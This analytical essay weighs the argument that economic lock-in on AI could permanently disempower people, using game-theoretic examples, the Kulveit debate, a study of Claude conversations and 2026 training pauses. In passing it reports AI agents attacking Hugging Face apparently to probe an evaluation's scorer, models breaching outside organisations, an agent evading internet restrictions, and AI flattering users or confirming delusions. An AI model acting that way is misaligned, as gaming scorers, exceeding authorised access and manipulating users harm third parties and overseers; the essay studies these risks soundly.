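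Bad behaviour by AI agents does not by itself show that economic lock-in leads to a loss of human control. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which tests AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The attack is alarming, but it is not evidence that the agents were trying to avoid shutdown, and lock-in did not cause it.

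Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, classify losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. They call a loss "bounded" if people can still contain it, even at great cost, and "strict" if it is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. A payment system that is ruinously expensive to stop could cause a bounded loss of control. Stix and colleagues leave gradual disempowerment out of their classification because it is too uncertain.

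*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing their influence over civilisation's direction and having no realistic means of ever regaining it. Dependence on AI doesn't imply either condition. Having to spend a billion euros to stop using an AI system would be a serious problem, but by this definition people who could still pay would not be permanently disempowered.

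### The argument for gradual disempowerment

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could permanently lose their influence without any AI system deliberately seizing power. Companies, governments and cultures need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If machines became more competitive than people in almost every role, including companionship, these institutions would have less reason to serve people. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence would be global and could lead to human extinction. They think making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this loss.

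With the cost of exit spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Competition rewards those who delegate work and decisions to AI.
2. Delegation makes it increasingly expensive to return the work to people.
3. People's formal authority then loses its force, because they can't afford to use it or no longer know enough to.
4. People lose the leverage that their labour and spending gave them, so companies and governments can ignore their objections.

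Rising exit costs could make a loss of human control permanent. If people could cheaply take work back from automated systems, they could recover their influence once they noticed they were losing it.

An argument with several steps can be weaker than it sounds. If it has four premises, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 41%. A 41% chance of permanent disempowerment would still be terrifying, and people could also lose control in some other way.

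### Two firms that automate against their own interests

Competition could trap firms in the same kind of prisoner's dilemma as the two analysts who both stopped checking AI's work. Two firms each choose whether to keep people in control of their decisions or to automate them. The table gives one firm's yearly profit in millions of euros, and the other firm faces the same choice:

| | Rival keeps human control | Rival automates |
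|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps human control | 10 | 7 |
| Firm automates | 12 | 8 |

If its rival keeps people in control, a firm earns 12 by automating and 10 by keeping people in control too. If the rival automates, the firm earns 8 by automating and 7 by keeping people in control. Both firms therefore automate and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept people in control.

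A binding rule that fines firms for automating can change this. With a fine of 3 million euros, a firm would earn 9 million by automating alone and 5 million by automating alongside its rival, so both firms would keep human control and earn 10 million. A fine of 1.5 million would be too small, because a firm that automated alone would still earn 10.5 million. One firm would then automate, and the other would keep human control because it would earn 7 million that way and only 6.5 million by automating too.

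Firms that compete year after year might keep human control without a rule. Suppose each of two firms keeps human control for as long as the other does, and automates for good if the other breaks the arrangement. A firm that breaks it gains 2 million once and then loses 2 million in every later year. Breaking it isn't worthwhile if the firm values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. Such arrangements are much harder to maintain when there are fifty firms, or when a firm can automate in secret.

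Lock-in makes the timing of a rule very important. Obeying the rule costs the firms nothing before either has automated, but afterwards each would have to rebuild its staff. If rebuilding costs 30 million euros and raises profit by 2 million a year, a firm needs 15 years to recover the money, so both will probably lobby against the rule that would once have helped them.

The game also leaves out customers. If profits fall to 8 because automation lowers prices, customers gain, and a rule against automating would work like a cartel. The game supports the worry about disempowerment only if automation destroys something that low prices don't make up for, such as the ability to correct a disastrous error.

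### How well the evidence supports each premise

**Competition does seem to reward delegation**, at least for some tasks. Most judges and hiring managers did worse when they overruled an algorithm, so an organisation that deferred to it would often have gained. However, managers at the car-parts retailer beat its tool on newer products, and the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment were not significantly faster with an assistant. Shopify and Coinbase ordered their staff to use AI, which shows that employers expect a gain, but that is weaker evidence than a measured one. None of these studies tests whether firms do worse when all of them automate, which is the assumption that makes the game a dilemma.

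The effect of delegation on exit costs depends on whether an organization is changing suppliers or returning work to people. The cost of changing suppliers may fall if AI agents take over the tedious parts of a migration. The Pentagon left Claude in just over seven months, but mostly for other AI models, so the case is little evidence about returning work to people. The Finnish accountants are better evidence. Their firm found it much harder to go back than it had expected, which supports the premise that automation makes return harder. But the accountants did relearn the work, so a decade of automation does not always make return impossible. They had old records and outside experts to help them, and nobody has observed a return to human work in a profession that had lost both.

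**Formal authority has weakened mainly for people who already had little power.** Sub-postmasters and Robodebt's victims had legal rights that did very little for them for years. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, however, overrode many scores that were wrongly low. Formal authority has worked well for senior officials. The Pentagon stopped using Claude on its secretary's orders, even during a war, and Italy's regulator made ChatGPT unavailable almost overnight. The premise therefore doesn't hold for everyone, but the pattern suggests that automated systems can shift power from ordinary people to those who run institutions.

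**There is little sign yet that people have lost their economic leverage.** Jobs for young people in occupations exposed to AI have declined relative to others, but experienced workers show no comparable gap. Hollywood's writers won protection by striking, and ChatGPT's subscribers got GPT-4o back for a while because they could cancel, so both groups could still withhold something a company needed. The premise is about a future in which companies need neither workers nor ordinary customers, and today's data can't show whether that will happen.

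It is also hard to say how much control people have now. GideonF (2025) claims in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* that people could lose power permanently even if they could still shut AI systems down. In a comment on the post, David Manheim objected that talk of disempowerment implies a loss of control that people currently have, but doesn't define that control. His objection is fair, because even a majority of voters can't quickly make a company switch off a model it has a legal right to run. Evidence that citizens are powerless against a system therefore doesn't show a decline unless they had more control before. Robodebt is better evidence of a decline than most cases, because officials investigated mismatches themselves before the government made citizens disprove them.

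### Whether everyone would lose power

The post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of the hypothesis involve either misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals people don't want, or a concentration of power, in which most people lose power but a few owners, executives and officials gain it. Its author can't see how the leaders of the biggest states and AI companies would lose power too if their AI systems served them faithfully. There are few enough of them to negotiate, they would meet repeatedly like the firms in the game, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of what was coming. After a couple of days with the paper, the author's rough guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

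Kulveit replied that the people nominally in charge of a large institution are often more like its servants than its masters. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, its leaders may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems instead serve one president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight that. The post's author asked why leaders wouldn't see the problem coming and change the systems' goals.

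One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that some leaders might foresee a loss of human control and accept it. A leader might agree to let an AI take over after a century in exchange for wealth and power until then, and rivals might have to make similar bargains to keep up. Leaders who want to cooperate may also fail to agree on how to share the gains. And if safe AI performs much worse than unsafe AI, competition could stop people from using safe AI even though it exists.

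Part of this dispute is over words. The post's author would count a world that has safe AI but uses unsafe AI as misaligned, while Kulveit's co-author blames competition. They could agree about what would happen and still disagree about whether to call it gradual disempowerment. The disagreement about leaders is more substantial, and the evidence so far supports the post, since leaders' orders have generally worked. But no government has yet delegated most of its decisions to AI.

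The post also makes the strongest case it can for the opposing view. In its scenario, about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs are all under pressure to use AI systems that devote over 99% of their output to the systems' own worthless aims. People adopt beliefs that excuse this and pay for AI that flatters them. The author found the scenario more convincing than expected, but still unlikely.

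Another suggestion in the post is to leave much of the work on this problem until later, because if the danger is gradual, people will have time to understand it and better AI to help them respond. This would be sensible if exit costs stayed the same, but if they rise, delay can be very expensive, as it was for the two firms that could have complied with a rule at no cost and later faced a bill of 30 million euros each.

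### Whether ownership and taxes would last

People could lose their jobs to AI without losing their income, because humans would still own the machines. The post argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and that if they do earn wages, governments can tax those wages. According to the post, this could still leave very few people holding economic power.

Suppose 100 people produce goods worth 10,000 euros a day. Each earns a wage of 60 euros, and the ten who own all the machines receive the remaining 4,000. AI then doubles production to 20,000 and eliminates wages. All the income still goes to people, but only to the ten owners. A 50% tax on it, shared equally among all 100, would give each person 100 euros a day, 40 more than the old wage.

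So the 90 could be much better off, as long as the tax lasts. Before, they could strike if the owners cut their pay, and the owners would lose production. Now a strike would cost the owners nothing, and the 90 depend entirely on the government to keep collecting the tax.

In the discussion of the post, Kulveit similarly argued that people would depend more heavily on the state, because both taxes and property rights need a state to enforce them. The post's author answered that property already depends completely on the state. Another participant replied that someone who loses their savings today can still work, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This seems right, because the legal basis of ownership would be the same but people could no longer fall back on work.

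Ownership may also fail to preserve influence. In a podcast interview, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, compared the future with the Industrial Revolution. The English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections, but mostly missed out on an enormous new source of wealth. Kings, who had once held absolute power, became figureheads. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name, although he has almost no say in how the government spends it.

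Participants in the discussion pointed out that kings lost power violently. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and James II was overthrown. That history looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss. The aristocracy is a better example for Duvenaud's purpose, but the influence it lost went to other people, so it also fits a shift of power better than the disempowerment of everyone. Both examples suggest that a group can stay rich for generations after losing control.

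Most people might not own the right assets. A participant noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Others replied that such restrictions would hinder AI systems at least as much, and would mainly favour the people allowed to invest.

### When delegation is worth the risk

Handing decisions over to AI could also be good. The post argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand over decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) develops a framework in which people keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. Similarly, an airline passenger who can't fly the plane still decides where to go and can choose a different airline next time.

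Her freedom to choose again matters because she might be wrong about the airline. Suppose a society believes there is a 90% chance that an AI system is well aligned. If it is, delegating a set of decisions to it brings a benefit of 100. If it isn't, and the society can never take the decisions back, delegating does harm of 500. The expected benefit is

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

If people could instead notice the problem and withdraw the system after harm of only 50, the expected benefit would rise to 85. The society should therefore be willing to give up benefits worth up to 45 to keep the ability to withdraw, for instance by training people to do the work and preserving records. This ability is worth less when the AI is more likely to be well aligned. With a 99% chance of good alignment, it is worth only 4.5.

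The post's case for delegation is persuasive if people can tell whether an AI is well aligned, but it doesn't justify becoming unable to reverse the decision. In practice, it is easy to delegate work and keep the ability to take it back. For example, a tax office could let AI assess every return while a small team keeps assessing some by hand.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues on different grounds. In their scenario, each change reinforces the next, and society slides towards disaster without much opposition. Jedlička thinks this is sociologically implausible because people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, which can slow or reverse the process. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers later attacked threshing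 machines. Many of the workers threatened by AI are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising.

Jedlička expects European labour protections, Chinese state control and America's lighter regulation to produce different rates of AI adoption, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely. A country that kept its human experts could help another to recover, although adopting AI slowly might also make it less competitive internationally.

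Path dependence could strengthen or weaken human control. Jedlička points to Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, a political decision that settled a dispute over incompatible railway gauges. An early decision about AI could likewise lock in a safeguard or a dangerous dependence.

Jedlička is right that the scenario needs an account of conflict, but resistance often fails. Jedlička concedes that the effects of machine-breaking were usually short-lived, and that suppressing a revolt can strengthen a government. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to hold off a revolution. Strikes also lose their power if employers no longer need workers. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, while people still have the leverage they would lose in the scenario.

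Lock-in can also create political support for keeping AI, because people who depend on it might organise to defend it. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs or relationships depend on AI, opposed by people who have lost their work or autonomy. The users who protested to stop a company from withdrawing GPT-4o were a small example of the first group.

Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them. The critique makes a smooth decline less plausible, but it doesn't show that people would keep control.

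### What chatbot conversations reveal

The best large-scale data on AI and personal autonomy come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations on the consumer version of Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain did this research at Anthropic, and their co-authors Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud also co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment".

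The study defines a person as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Researchers can rarely see someone's true values in a conversation, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, it counted cases where an AI confirmed a user's delusions or a user let the AI make most of their personal decisions.

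A small AI model first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical requests. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. It also looked for signs of actual harm in conversations where the potential was moderate or severe, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written. The results were:

| Finding | Share of all conversations |
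|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments, or to distort actions | Each between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had actually taken actions against their values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

The rates are low, but 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, since a user who regrets following the AI's advice may never return to say so. Errors in the ratings could make the figures too high or too low. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that standard counts a moderate rating and a severe one as agreement.

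Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Some users asked for word-for-word romantic messages dozens of times in a single conversation. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received more positive ratings than average. Their share also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. If users reward an AI for weakening their judgment, competition for users could make the problem worse. This gives some support to Kulveit and colleagues' account of competition.

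But the study can't show whether society is losing control. It examined single conversations, so it couldn't track a person over a year or measure what share of people were affected. The 0.076% could represent many people having one bad conversation each, or a few having hundreds.

The study also mostly set aside the kind of delegation that matters for economic lock-in. About 40% of the conversations were about software, and the study rated these as low-risk because they rarely involve personal values. A company that could no longer maintain its payment system without Claude would hardly affect the results. Sharma and colleagues deliberately don't count lost skills as disempowerment unless people need those skills to understand the world or act on their values. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Not counting that loss is reasonable for one traveller,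 but a society where nobody could navigate without GPS would be in trouble if GPS failed.

Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link between individual and social disempowerment. Teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work reflected human values less well. Testing this would require following organisations over time and comparing what their members wanted with what the organisations produced. Whatever the rate of harmful chats, people could have lost a lot of control in offices and governments, or none.

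### Stopping a model before and after release

Two AI developers showed in 2026 that they could halt some of their work despite strong competition. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some riskier training for several weeks after three of its models breached outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

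OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access. It said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

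These decisions contradict the strongest version of the claim about competition, that no developer can stop while its rivals continue. Pausing delays products and leaves expensive staff and computers with less to do, though neither company has published the cost. But a developer whose agents have just attacked another company also has selfish reasons to pause, including possible lawsuits and regulation, so these decisions don't show that a company would stop over a danger that hadn't yet embarrassed it. The summer pauses also lasted only weeks, so they don't show that a company would give up a profitable line of research for years.

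Cases where a developer stops an unreleased model are weak evidence about lock-in, because the developer mostly bears the cost itself. No hospital has rebuilt its records around the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra, and no user has grown attached to it. Withdrawing a model after release would also impose costs on its users. If 10,000 companies relied on it and each had to spend 32,000 euros on a replacement, as in the invoice example, they would lose 320 million euros in total. They would have good reason to oppose the withdrawal, and a regulator would hesitate to order it if the evidence of danger was uncertain.

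Developers can still withdraw a released model. Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days in 2026, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o after its users won a delay of about six months. Both developers had other models to offer. Withdrawal would be much harder if a fault affected every model that could do the job, because customers would need people to take over.

Preparing for a withdrawal costs least before customers depend on the model. A supplier can keep an older version running for customers to return to. If this cut the cost of a withdrawal from 32,000 euros per company to 2,000, the total would fall from 320 million euros to 20 million, and a regulator could act on much weaker evidence of danger. For work that can't safely stop, such as paying benefits or treating patients, deployers would also need staff who regularly practise doing it without any AI model.
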